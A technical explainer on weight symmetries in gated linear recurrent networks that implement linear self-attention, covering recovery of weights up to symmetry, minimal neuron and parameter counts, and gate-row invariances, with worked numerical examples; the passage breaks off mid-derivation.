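# Weight symmetries and redundant parameters in gated recurrent networks, and the limits of recovering weights from trained models

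## What is a gated linear recurrent network, and what counts as recovering its weights?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. A gated linear recurrent network updates this list linearly, multiplying each number by a constant factor and adding a quantity that depends on the new item. All of the network's nonlinearity comes from its gates, which are multiplications before and after this update. The numbers that training adjusts are the network's weights, or parameters.

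A gated linear recurrent network can produce exactly the same outputs with very different weights. This matters to anyone who trains a network and then examines how it works, or who tries to copy a network from its outputs. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) showed that these networks can implement linear self-attention, a simplified form of the mechanism central to most language models. They also remarked in passing that the many interchangeable weight settings make "exact weight retrieval nearly impossible". Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as retrieving the weights and what information about the network is available.

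Some large language models now use relatives of these networks. *SinkState* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.3-Flash among the leading models that mix linear recurrent layers with ordinary attention. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is built on a recurrence called Kimi Delta Attention, according to the company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). The model uses this recurrence in three of every four attention layers (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). The recurrences in these models are more elaborate than the one Zucchet and colleagues studied, which can be written in two lines.

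### The network

Each entry of the hidden state is the value of one hidden neuron. At every step, the network multiplies the neuron's old value by a constant called its decay factor. With a decay factor of 0.5, half of the old value remains after one step and a quarter after two. The two extreme cases matter most here. A memory neuron has a decay factor of 1, so it sums its inputs over time, while a query neuron has a decay factor of 0, so it holds only the current input's contribution.

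The elementwise product $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry: $(2,3)\odot(5,-1)=(10,-3)$. Here, a gate applies two matrices to the same vector and takes the elementwise product of the results. Entry $j$ of the output depends only on row $j$ of each matrix and the input vector, so these two rows form a gate row pair. In many other architectures, one of the two results first passes through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and "gate" often means that branch alone. Zucchet and colleagues drop the sigmoid and multiply the two results directly.

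The input gate feeds the hidden state. The output gate multiplies combinations of hidden neurons with one another, and a last matrix $D$, the readout, adds up the products to give the output. In symbols, for input $x_t$, hidden state $h_t$ and output $y_t$ at step $t$,

$$h_t=\lambda\odot h_{t-1}+g^{\text{in}}(x_t),\qquad y_t=D\,g^{\text{out}}(h_t),$$

$$g^{\text{in}}(x)=(W^{\text{in}}_{\text{m}}x)\odot(W^{\text{in}}_{\text{x}}x),\qquad g^{\text{out}}(h)=(W^{\text{out}}_{\text{m}}h)\odot(W^{\text{out}}_{\text{x}}h).$$

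The vector $\lambda$ holds the decay factors, and the state starts at $h_0=0$. The recurrence is "diagonal" because each neuron's old value affects only its own new value. Zucchet and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input so that a gate can multiply a quantity by 1 and pass it through unchanged. With $d$ original input entries, $n$ hidden neurons and $p$ products in the output gate, the input gate's matrices have $n$ rows and $d+1$ columns, the output gate's have $p$ rows and $n$ columns, and $D$ has $d$ rows and $p$ columns. Every output is a polynomial in the inputs of degree at most four, because the input gate multiplies two linear expressions and the output gate multiplies two of the results.

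The published equations compute $h_{t+1}$ from $x_t$ but $y_t$ from $h_t$, so read literally, the current input would have no effect on the current output. The attention layer that the network has to match does use $x_t$ at step $t$. The equations above fix this mismatch by including $x_t$ in $h_t$. Jiang and colleagues write their recurrences in the same way.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to watch all this happen. Let the input be a single number $x_t$, with the constant 1 appended, and set

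$$W^{\text{in}}_{\text{x}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{\text{in}}_{\text{m}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{\text{out}}_{\text{x}}=(1\;\;0),\quad W^{\text{out}}_{\text{m}}=(0\;\;1),\quad D=1.$$

The input gate sends $2x_t\cdot x_t=2x_t^2$ to the memory neuron and $3x_t\cdot 1=3x_t$ to the query neuron. The output gate multiplies the two neurons' values. For the inputs 1, 2 and −1, the network computes the following values.

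| Step | Input | Memory neuron | Query neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | −1 | 10 + 2 = 12 | −3 | −36 |

If the memory neuron's decay factor were 0.5, its values would be 2, 9 and 6.5, because the early inputs would fade. If we took the published indexing literally, the outputs would be 0, 6 and 60, the same numbers one step late.

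### Linear self-attention

Attention lets each item in a sequence draw on the items before it. The layer has three weight matrices and computes three vectors from every input: a value $v_t=W_Vx_t$, a key $k_t=W_Kx_t$ and a query $q_t=W_Qx_t$. It scores each earlier input, and the current one, by the inner product of that input's key with the current query. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its score. Ordinary attention first passes the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out, and the sum can then be regrouped:

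$$y_t=\sum_{t'\le t}v_{t'}\,(k_{t'}^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{t'\le t}v_{t'}k_{t'}^\top\Big)q_t.$$

The matrix in brackets does not involve the current query, so the layer can store only this matrix, add $v_tk_t^\top$ to it at each step, and discard the old inputs, whereas softmax attention must keep every past key and value. *LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) starts from this plain recurrence, $S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top$ with output $S_tq_t$, and describes current designs as additions to it: factors that decay the old state, factors that scale what the layer writes, and a correction that erases whatever the state already held under the current key.

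The stored matrix works as a lookup table. Suppose the layer has taken in the value (3, 5) with the key (1, 0), and then the value (2, 7) with the key (0, 1). The sum of the two products is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\5&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\5&7\end{pmatrix},$$

and the query (0, 1) picks out its right-hand column, (2, 7). Keys that overlap would return a blend of the two values.

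For one-dimensional inputs the three matrices are single numbers, and the two-neuron network above is linear self-attention with $W_V=2$, $W_K=1$ and $W_Q=3$. At step 3 the formula gives $2(1+4+1)\cdot(-3)=-36$, as in the table. The construction for longer input vectors follows the same pattern with many more neurons.

### Different weights, the same function

The simplest case of interchangeable weights comes from feedforward networks, which have no recurrence. Suppose a network has a single input $x$ and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes $\max(0,2x)$, the second computes $\max(0,1-x)$, and the output is three times the first plus five times the second. Listing the neurons in the opposite order, each with its own weights, changes the input weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), the constants from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the output weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3). The network still adds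 the same two terms, so both versions give 5.5 at $x=0.5$, for example.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write the general case with a permutation matrix $P$, which only reorders entries. In a network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ applies the same function to each entry, replacing $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$ leaves the output unchanged, because $\sigma(Pz)=P\sigma(z)$ and $P^\top P=I$. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. If $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,\cdot)$, the output also stays the same when a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by any positive factor and its outgoing weights are divided by that factor. Because the factor can vary continuously, the equivalent settings form a continuum.

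A change of this kind is a parameter symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the strictest form as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every setting of the weights and every input. The survey also covers looser forms, such as transformations that preserve only the training loss or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. The strict form is the relevant one here because two networks that agree on one batch may give different outputs on another.

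The equivalence class of a network is the set of all weight settings, within its architecture, that compute the same function. This set is also called a fiber of the map from weights to functions. The familiar symmetries, reordering neurons and positively rescaling weights, turn a network into others in its class, but they may not reach all of it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron computing $\max(0,ax+b)$. Its output is always zero both when $a=b=0$ and when $a=0$, $b=-1$, but no positive rescaling turns 0 into −1, and there is no other neuron to swap with. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call weights "identifiable" only when reordering and rescaling account for the whole class.

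### What recovery can mean

The two-neuron network contains fifteen numbers, counting the zeros and the two decay factors. Exact recovery means obtaining those fifteen numbers and no others.

Its output is $6x_t$ times the sum of the squared inputs so far. The value, key and query weights 2, 1 and 3 affect the output only through their product. Someone who recovered 1, 2 and 3 instead would have a different network with identical behaviour. That would be recovery up to symmetry, which means finding some member of the equivalence class, with no guarantee as to which.

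Functional recovery is an even weaker criterion, because any system that gives the same outputs on all inputs counts, whatever its architecture. A linear self-attention layer with three weights qualifies, as does a short program that keeps a running sum of squares and multiplies it by $6x_t$. Deng and colleagues make the same distinction between functional equivalence across different architectures and equivalence within a fixed one, and they place parameter symmetries in the second category.

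The literature on copying models uses terms that don't correspond exactly to these. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) use "functionally equivalent extraction" for a copy that agrees with the original on every possible input. They count networks as equivalent even if one has an extra, inactive neuron, so their notion is closer to functional recovery than to recovery up to symmetry. They also describe weaker goals, such as agreement on inputs from some chosen distribution. A copy that meets this goal can still be wrong on unusual inputs, in which case it is only a partial recovery of the function.

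### Who is doing the recovering

How hard it is to recover weights depends on access. An outsider who can submit inputs and read outputs has what security researchers call black-box access. Without side information, exact recovery is then logically impossible, because different weights, such as 2, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 3 in the example, can give the same outputs for every input. Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction a strawman for this reason and conclude that input-output access can at best identify the equivalence class.

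An investigator with white-box access already has the trained weights, so exact recovery in the plain sense is trivial. The difficulty is working out what the weights do, which can be very hard for networks in general. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function, given their weights, is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Even in easy architectures, the weights can be misleading. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) illustrates this with a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network, in which the weights and hidden activity drift continuously while the output stays the same. Someone who inspected two points on that walk might well conclude that the networks worked differently.

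The "nearly impossible" remark concerns an investigator with white-box access. Zucchet and colleagues make it at the end of a discussion of how many neurons their construction needs, just after describing changes that don't affect the output, such as reordering and rescaling the rows of a gate or storing the query in another form that the readout undoes. They write in the next sentence that these considerations will be useful for reverse-engineering trained networks. In the experiment that follows, they trained a recurrent student to imitate a linear self-attention teacher and had access to all of the student's weights.

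So "retrieval", which the paper does not define, can hardly mean obtaining the student's weights. The most natural reading is that one should not expect to find the construction's matrices, or the teacher's own $W_V$, $W_K$ and $W_Q$, entry for entry in the trained weights, even when the student computes the teacher's function exactly. The passage does not discuss an outsider who has only inputs and outputs.

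## How many parameters does the network need, and how many does it use?

Zucchet and colleagues construct a gated linear recurrent network from any linear self-attention layer, though one should not expect to find the construction's matrices in a trained network. Each hidden neuron holds one number. For inputs with $d$ entries, the sum of the value-key products is a $d\times d$ matrix, so $d^2$ memory neurons hold its entries and $d$ query neurons hold the current query.

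### The construction, matrix by matrix

The case $d=2$ is small enough to print. Write $V_1,V_2$ for the rows of $W_V$, and likewise for $W_K$ and $W_Q$. The input gate sees the two input entries followed by the constant 1, and its matrices and the decay factors are

$$W^{\text{in}}_{\text{x}}=\begin{pmatrix}V_1&0\\V_1&0\\V_2&0\\V_2&0\\Q_1&0\\Q_2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{\text{in}}_{\text{m}}=\begin{pmatrix}K_1&0\\K_2&0\\K_1&0\\K_2&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

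The first four gate row pairs multiply each entry of the value by each entry of the key, and the memory neurons sum these products over time. The last two pairs multiply an entry of the query by 1, and the query neurons keep it for one step. The output gate and the readout are

$$W^{\text{out}}_{\text{x}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{\text{out}}_{\text{m}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

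Suppose the memory neurons hold 3, 2, 5 and 7 once the current input is included, and the query is (1, 2). The output gate forms the products $3\cdot1$, $2\cdot2$, $5\cdot1$ and $7\cdot2$. $D$ then adds the first two and the last two separately to give (7, 19), which is the stored matrix times the query.

For general $d$, we number the memory neurons $i=(a-1)d+b$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 1 to $d$. Neuron $i$ receives $(W_Vx)_a(W_Kx)_b$. In the output gate, product $i$ is neuron $i$ times entry $b$ of the query, and $D$ adds this product to output $a$.

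The formulas in the paper's appendix need correction before anyone implements them. They compute $a$ and $b$ from $i$ by integer division and remainder, which is right only if the division rounds up and a remainder of 0 counts as $d$. The formula for $W^{\text{out}}_{\text{x}}$ also restricts the nonzero entries to the first $d$ columns when it should allow the first $d^2$. A network built from the formula as printed would compute the first output entry correctly and return zero for the others.

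The plain construction thus has $d^2+d$ hidden neurons. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the same number for one-head linear attention described as a recurrent layer, and $H(d^2+d)$ for $H$ heads.

### Fewer hidden neurons

Some of those neurons are unnecessary. If we pull the weight matrices out of the sum, the attention layer becomes

$$y_t=W_V\Big(\sum_{t'\le t}x_{t'}x_{t'}^\top\Big)W_K^\top W_Q\,x_t.$$

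The key and query matrices affect the output only through the product $W_K^\top W_Q$. If $W_V$ is invertible, we can replace $W_K$ by $W_V$ and $W_Q$ by $W_V^{-\top}W_K^\top W_Q$ without changing this product. The keys now equal the values, so the stored matrix $\sum v_{t'}v_{t'}^\top$ is symmetric and its entries below the diagonal repeat the ones above. The network then needs only $d(d+1)/2$ memory neurons and $d$ query neurons. At $d=4$ this is 14 neurons, compared with 20 in the plain construction.

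At one point the appendix makes this depend on $W_Q$ being invertible, but the argument uses the invertibility of $W_V$ (or, in a variant, $W_K$). A recurrent network can reach the same count without requiring any of these matrices to be invertible. It can store $\sum x_{t'}x_{t'}^\top$, which is always symmetric, hold $W_K^\top W_Qx_t$ in the query neurons, and leave the multiplication by $W_V$ to the readout.

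Zucchet and colleagues say that $d(d+1)/2+d$ is the minimum when $W_V$ is invertible, but $W_K^\top W_Q$ has to be invertible too. Suppose $W_K^\top W_Q$ has rank one, so that it equals $kq^\top$ for two vectors $k$ and $q$. The output is then $W_V\sum x_{t'}(k^\top x_{t'})$ times the number $q^\top x_t$, so four memory neurons and one query neuron are enough at $d=4$, whatever $W_V$ is.

When both matrices are invertible, the minimum for networks with decay factors of 0 and 1 follows from counting what the neurons must store and provide. Two input histories with different sums $\sum x_{t'}x_{t'}^\top$ lead to different outputs for some next input, so the memory neurons must store $d(d+1)/2$ independent numbers. They can't also provide the query, because multiplying memory neurons by one another would produce terms quadratic in the stored sums. Attention has no such terms, and any combination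 in which they cancel is zero. The query therefore needs $d$ separate neurons.

For teachers with low-rank matrices, Zucchet and colleagues give a bound of

$$\operatorname{rank}(W_K^\top W_Q)\,\big(\operatorname{rank}(W_V)+1\big)$$

hidden neurons. They factor both matrices by singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix of rank $r$ through $r$ input directions and $r$ output directions. Written in these directions, the stored matrix is zero outside a block whose height is the rank of $W_V$ and whose width is the rank of $W_K^\top W_Q$. The query needs only as many entries as this block has columns. With $d=12$ and all three matrices cut to rank 6, the bound is $6\times7=42$, where the plain construction would take 156 neurons and the symmetric one 90. In their experiment with such teachers, the students' loss dropped at about 42 neurons.

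The bound is only an upper limit because it ignores symmetry. At $d=4$ with full rank it gives 20 again, not 14. Both savings fit into one formula. Let $r_V$ and $r_A$ be the ranks of $W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and let $s$ be the number of dimensions that the row space of $W_V$ shares with the column space of $W_K^\top W_Q$. Two entries of the stored matrix coincide only when both of the directions involved lie in the shared part, so the count is

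$$r_Vr_A-\frac{s(s-1)}{2}+r_A.$$

Full rank means $s=d$, which gives 14 when $d=4$. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of a twelve-dimensional space almost surely share no direction, so $s=0$ and the figure of 42 is still correct.

### Fewer products in the output gate

The plain output gate forms $d^2$ products, one for each entry of the stored matrix. When that matrix is symmetric, $d(d+1)/2$ products suffice, although each off-diagonal entry has to multiply two different entries of the query. Solomonik and Bläser (2026), in *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation*, write out the method. For a symmetric matrix $S$ and a vector $q$, form

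$$P_{ij}=S_{ij}(q_i+q_j)\ \text{ for } i<j,\qquad P_{ii}=\Big(S_{ii}-\sum_{j\ne i}S_{ij}\Big)q_i.$$

Entry $i$ of $Sq$ is the sum of all the products that have $i$ as an index. The off-diagonal products contribute the wanted terms $S_{ij}q_j$ but also unwanted terms $S_{ij}q_i$, which $P_{ii}$ subtracts.

With $S=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&7\end{pmatrix}$ and $q=(1,2)$, the three products are $2\cdot3=6$, $(3-2)\cdot1=1$ and $(7-2)\cdot2=10$. The output is $(1+6,\;10+6)=(7,16)$, as ordinary multiplication gives with four products.

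The output gate can do this directly. Each row of its matrices takes a linear combination of hidden neurons, so one row can compute $S_{ii}-\sum_{j\ne i}S_{ij}$ and the row paired with it can select $q_i$. At $d=4$, this reduces the number of gate row pairs from sixteen to ten.

Ten is also the minimum for a network that multiplies a general symmetric $4\times4$ matrix by a general query. Ye and Lim (2016), in *Fast structured matrix computations*, proved that $d(d+1)/2$ is optimal for methods in which one factor of every product uses only the matrix and the other only the vector. An output gate doesn't have this restriction, because a row may mix memory neurons with query neurons. A theorem of Shmuel Winograd, stated and proved in Zellini's *Complexity in Matrix Computation*, covers the mixed products too. To apply it, we list the $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries of $S$ as a vector $s$ and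 write $Sq$ as $C(q)\,s$, where the entries of $C(q)$ are entries of $q$ or zero. By the theorem, this computation requires at least one multiplication per column of $C(q)$, provided that no combination of the columns with fixed coefficients, not all zero, is constant. That condition holds here because every such combination contains some entry of $q$.

A gate of minimal size can compute the same result from different sets of products. In the two-dimensional example, $2\cdot(1-2)=-2$, $(3+2)\cdot1=5$ and $(7+2)\cdot2=18$ also determine the answer, since $5-(-2)=7$ and $18+(-2)=16$. Ye and Lim use another set for $d=4$. Over the complex numbers, they split the symmetric matrix into two matrices that are constant along their anti-diagonals, one of size 4 that takes seven products and one of size 2 that takes three. So an investigator who finds exactly ten gate row pairs in a trained network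 still can't predict what is in them.

### Where the parameters are

With $n$ hidden neurons and $p$ products in the output gate, the network has

$$2n(d+1)+n+2pn+dp$$

parameters. The terms belong to the input gate, the decay factors, the output gate and the readout, in that order. In the plain construction $n=d^2+d$ and $p=d^2$, and the total comes to $2d^4+5d^3+5d^2+3d$.

The fourth power comes entirely from the output gate. Its two matrices each have about $d^2$ rows, and every row has a weight for each of about $d^2$ hidden neurons, though the construction uses only one weight per row. The input gate has as many rows, but each has only $d+1$ entries. The symmetric construction roughly halves both $n$ and $p$ for large $d$, which reduces the leading term to $d^4/2$.

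A different gate removes the fourth power. In the side-gated variant of Zucchet and colleagues, the current input reaches the gate directly:

$$y_t=D\big((W^{\text{side}}x_t)\odot h_t\big).$$

Row $i$ of $W^{\text{side}}$ is the row of $W_Q$ that produces the query entry multiplying memory neuron $i$. The query neurons and the constant 1 are no longer needed, and each memory neuron goes into exactly one product, so the gate has no weights for choosing among neurons. The total is $4d^3+d^2$ parameters, or about 4 million at $d=100$, compared with 205 million in the plain construction and 30,000 in the attention layer.

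The appendix adds that the saving from symmetry carries over to side gating. This requires the products $P_{ij}$, because if the neurons below the diagonal were simply deleted, each remaining off-diagonal neuron would have to multiply two query entries, and the side gate multiplies it only once. When keys equal values, the diagonal combination $S_{ii}-\sum_{j\ne i}S_{ij}$ is the running sum of $v_i\big(v_i-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j\big)$. This is one product of two linear expressions, so the input gate can write it directly into a memory neuron. At $d=4$, ten hidden neurons and 170 parameters are then enough.

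### How many numbers determine the function

The attention layer's $3d^2$ parameters are themselves more than its function needs. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, determined which weights give the same function when attention has no softmax. They first treat the layer as having two matrices, $W_V$ and $A=W_K^\top W_Q$. For sequences of at least two items, two such layers compute the same function only if their matrices are related by

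$$A'=c\,A,\qquad W_V'=\tfrac1c\,W_V$$

for some nonzero number $c$. There are two exceptions. The zero function arises whenever either matrix is zero. If both matrices have rank one, with $A=kq^\top$ and $W_V=hv^\top$, exchanging $k$ and $v$ also leaves the function unchanged. Randomly drawn weights with $d\ge2$ avoid both cases with probability one.

Many pairs $W_K$, $W_Q$ give the same $A$. Any invertible matrix $C$ turns them into another pair, $CW_K$ and $C^{-\top}W_Q$, with the same product, and when $A$ is invertible there are no other pairs. The choice of $C$ takes up $d^2$ of the parameters and the scalar $c$ takes up one more, so the function dimension is

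$$3d^2-d^2-1=2d^2-1.$$

For $d=1$ this is 1, which matches the earlier example, where only the product of the weights 2, 1 and 3 mattered. For $d=4$ it is 31.

The theorem is about attention in which every position draws on the whole sequence, including later items, whereas the recurrent network has to match a causal layer that sees only the past and present. The result carries over all the same, because the proof compares outputs at just one position. At the last position of a sequence, a causal layer has seen everything and gives the same output as the other kind. Take a sequence of two items, $u$ and then $x$. The last output is

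$$W_V(uu^\top+xx^\top)Ax=(W_Vx)(x^\top Ax)+(W_Vu)(u^\top Ax).$$

If two layers agree on all $u$ and $x$, they agree on each of the two terms separately, since only the second contains $u$. Randomly drawn weights with $d\ge2$ almost surely give a $W_V$ of rank at least two and a quadratic form $x^\top Ax$ that is not zero everywhere. Because polynomials factor uniquely up to constant factors, the first term then determines $W_V$ and the quadratic form up to a scalar. Adding a matrix $B$ with $B^\top=-B$ to $A$ does not change the quadratic form, so the first term does not fully determine $A$. The second term determines the rest of $A$, because there $A$ stands between two different vectors.

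These numbers depend on the design of the layer. A head is a separate set of keys, queries and values within one layer, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds that a head of width $D$ leaves $D^2$ of its query-key parameters undetermined. One head of width 4 therefore leaves 16 of 32 undetermined, while two heads of width 2 leave only 8 of 32. Softmax removes the freedom to choose the scalar $c$, since multiplying the scores by a constant before exponentiating them changes the attention weights. Henry and colleagues proved this for one layer, which makes the function dimension $2d^2$, and conjectured the corresponding statement for deeper networks. Konda (2026) has since proved the conjecture in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* for stacks of unmasked single-head layers, with a class of normalizations that includes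 softmax. The freedom to choose $C$ remains in these stacks too.

Stacking layers without softmax increases the surplus. For $l$ such layers of constant width $d$, Henry and colleagues' formula gives a function dimension of $d^2(l+1)-l$ under mild conditions. They say deep stacks have 50% more parameters than this. But with three $d\times d$ matrices per layer, there are $3d^2l$ parameters, which is close to three times the dimension when $l$ and $d$ are large.

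### The counts for four-dimensional inputs

Zucchet and colleagues' main experiment used a teacher with $d=4$ and a student with 100 hidden neurons and 100 products before the readout. After training, they could remove all but 14 hidden neurons and 13 products, and merge three of the remaining products into one. The paper reports these neuron counts and the growth rates, but not the recurrent networks' parameter totals. The totals in the table are calculated from the matrix sizes and include zero entries.

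| At $d=4$ | Hidden neurons | Products | Parameters or dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function dimension of the attention layer | – | – | 31 |
| Attention layer | – | – | 48 |
| Side-gated construction, symmetric | 10 | 10 | 170 |
| Side-gated construction, plain | 16 | 16 | 272 |
| Input and output gates, symmetric | 14 | 10 | 474 |
| Student after pruning and merging | 14 | 11 | 506 |
| Student after pruning | 14 | 13 | 570 |
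| Input and output gates, plain | 20 | 16 | 924 |
| Student as trained | 100 | 100 | 21,500 |

The pruned student has the minimum number of hidden neurons and, after merging, one product more than the minimum. In this sense, the trained student used very few of its parameters. It began with almost 450 times as many parameters as its teacher, but the part that affected the output was smaller than the plain construction.

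Most of the plain construction's 924 entries are also idle. Of these entries, 712 are zeros, 68 are ones, and the other 144 are copies of the 48 attention weights, with each row of $W_V$ and $W_K$ appearing four times. This is easy to see in a hand-built network, but training need not keep the copies equal or the zeros at zero, as long as the deviations cancel in the output.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity

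Adding a hidden neuron with all its weights at zero to the trained student would add 211 parameters and change no output, so the size of the network is a poor measure of the function's complexity. The 31 dimensions of the attention family are a better measure because they do not depend on how a particular network stores the function. Henry and colleagues argue that the dimension, not the parameter count, also matters for learning. It replaces the parameter count in estimates of how many examples a model needs, and those estimates grow in proportion to it.

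The 31 directions are those in which an attention layer can vary, but the recurrent student can also compute functions that no attention layer computes, so subtracting 31 from 21,500 does not give the size of the student's equivalence class. For example, if all its decay factors are 0, the student can produce any polynomial of degree four or less in the four current inputs, separately for each output. Such a polynomial has 70 coefficients, so the four outputs together give at least 280 independent directions. Intermediate decay factors add more. Counting the directions that leave the student's function unchanged requires examining its symmetries.

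Dimension also has limits as a measure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which a family of functions can assign every possible pattern of two labels, and a sine wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any such pattern on arbitrarily many well-chosen points. Linear attention can't do this on sequences of a fixed length, because its outputs are cubic polynomials with a fixed number of coefficients. Henry and colleagues' use of dimension is therefore reasonable for linear attention, though it would be misleading for the sine curves.

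The dimension does not identify the function that a given network computes, either. Henry and colleagues estimated the dimension for two-layer softmax networks as the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, on 250 random inputs. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) proves that, where this rank is constant, it gives the number of directions available near the current function but does not determine which function that is. A linear model $\theta^\top x$ has the same Jacobian for every $\theta$, but its error on a task can be zero or arbitrarily large. Two student networks could likewise have the same rank and parameter count but imitate different teachers.

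## Which changes to a gate's rows leave the output the same?

Consider one gate and the linear map that follows it. Let $A$ and $B$ be the gate's two matrices, with $n$ rows each, and let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the rows of pair $j$. The matrix $D$ has one column $d_j$ for each product, so for an input vector $x$ the output is

$$y=D\big((Ax)\odot(Bx)\big)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}d_j\,(a_j\cdot x)(b_j\cdot x).$$

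For the output gate of the recurrent network, $x$ is the hidden state and $D$ is the readout. For the input gate, which sends its products to the hidden neurons, the columns of the output gate's matrices take the place of $D$.

### Exchanging, rescaling and reordering

We can exchange $a_j$ and $b_j$ because the order of two factors does not affect their product. We can also multiply $a_j$ by any nonzero number $c$ and divide $b_j$ by it, since $c$ cancels. For example, if the two rows are (1, 2) and (3, −1) and the input is (2, 1), the branches give 4 and 5, and the product is 20. After an exchange they give 5 and 4, and with $c=10$ they give 40 and 0.5. The product is still 20 in both cases, so no later weight has to change.

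Two other changes alter what the gate passes on, so we have to adjust $D$ to keep the output the same. If we reorder the pairs, we have to reorder the columns of $D$ in the same way, as with the neurons of a feedforward network. If we multiply $a_j$ by $s$ and leave $b_j$ unchanged, the product is also multiplied by $s$, so we have to divide $d_j$ by $s$.

| Change | New gate rows | Compensation in later weights |
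|---|---|---|
| Exchange within pair $j$ | $b_j,\;a_j$ | None |
| Paired rescaling | $c\,a_j,\;b_j/c$ | None |
| Reordering by a permutation matrix $P$ | $PA,\;PB$ | $D$ becomes $DP^\top$ |
| Rescaling a whole product | $s\,a_j,\;b_j$ | $d_j$ becomes $d_j/s$ |

Reordering the input gate's row pairs also reorders the decay factors, because each pair feeds its own hidden neuron. Scaling a pair's product by $s$ multiplies that neuron's value by $s$ at every step, because the recurrence is linear. Dividing the neuron's column by $s$ in both output-gate matrices cancels this change.

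Zucchet and colleagues mention "permutations of rows between its two matrices". This seems to mean moving a row from one matrix to the other, as in the first line of the table, rather than reordering the pairs. In the same sentence they describe multiplying and dividing "these two rows" by a constant, which only makes sense for the two rows of one pair. An investigator can exchange rows within a pair without looking at the rest of the network, whereas reordering the pairs and leaving $D$ unchanged would break the network.

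*Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) derives the exchange and the paired rescaling for feedforward layers. Both still hold if a nonlinear function acts on the product of the two branches, but the exchange generally fails if the function acts on only one branch, as in sigmoid and SiLU gates.

The $n$ pairs can be exchanged in $2^n$ combinations and ordered in $n!$ ways, which gives $2^n\,n!$ discrete versions of the same gate, or 3,715,891,200 for ten pairs. Each pair also has two continuous freedoms, the factors $c$ and $s$, for a total of $2n$. (Negative factors flip signs. If we allow only positive factors and count the sign patterns separately, the discrete total is multiplied by $4^n$.) The student that Zucchet and colleagues trained has 100 pairs in each gate, which gives 400 continuous freedoms among its 21,500 parameters. If the table were complete,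 symmetry would account for less than 2% of the student's parameters.

The first two lines of the table list every change that preserves a single nonzero product, but sums of products allow many more. The expression $(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$ is a polynomial, and polynomials factor uniquely up to order and constants, so any other pair of rows with the same product is the original pair swapped, rescaled, or both.

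### Each output as a quadratic form

We can write one product as $(a_j\cdot x)(b_j\cdot x)=x^\top(a_jb_j^\top)x$. The outer product $a_jb_j^\top$ is a matrix that contains every entry of $a_j$ times every entry of $b_j$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, call it an interaction matrix, because it specifies how each pair of inputs interacts. Output $i$ of the gate and the linear map is then a quadratic form

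$$y_i=x^\top K_i\,x,\qquad K_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_{ij}\,a_jb_j^\top,$$

whose kernel $K_i$ is a weighted sum of outer products.

The kernel still contains more than the function does. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $\tfrac12(K+K^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $N$ with $N^\top=-N$. The number $x^\top Nx$ equals its own transpose, $x^\top N^\top x=-x^\top Nx$, so it is zero. For the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1),

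$$ab^\top=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\6&-2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has the symmetric part}\quad\begin{pmatrix}3&2.5\\2.5&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

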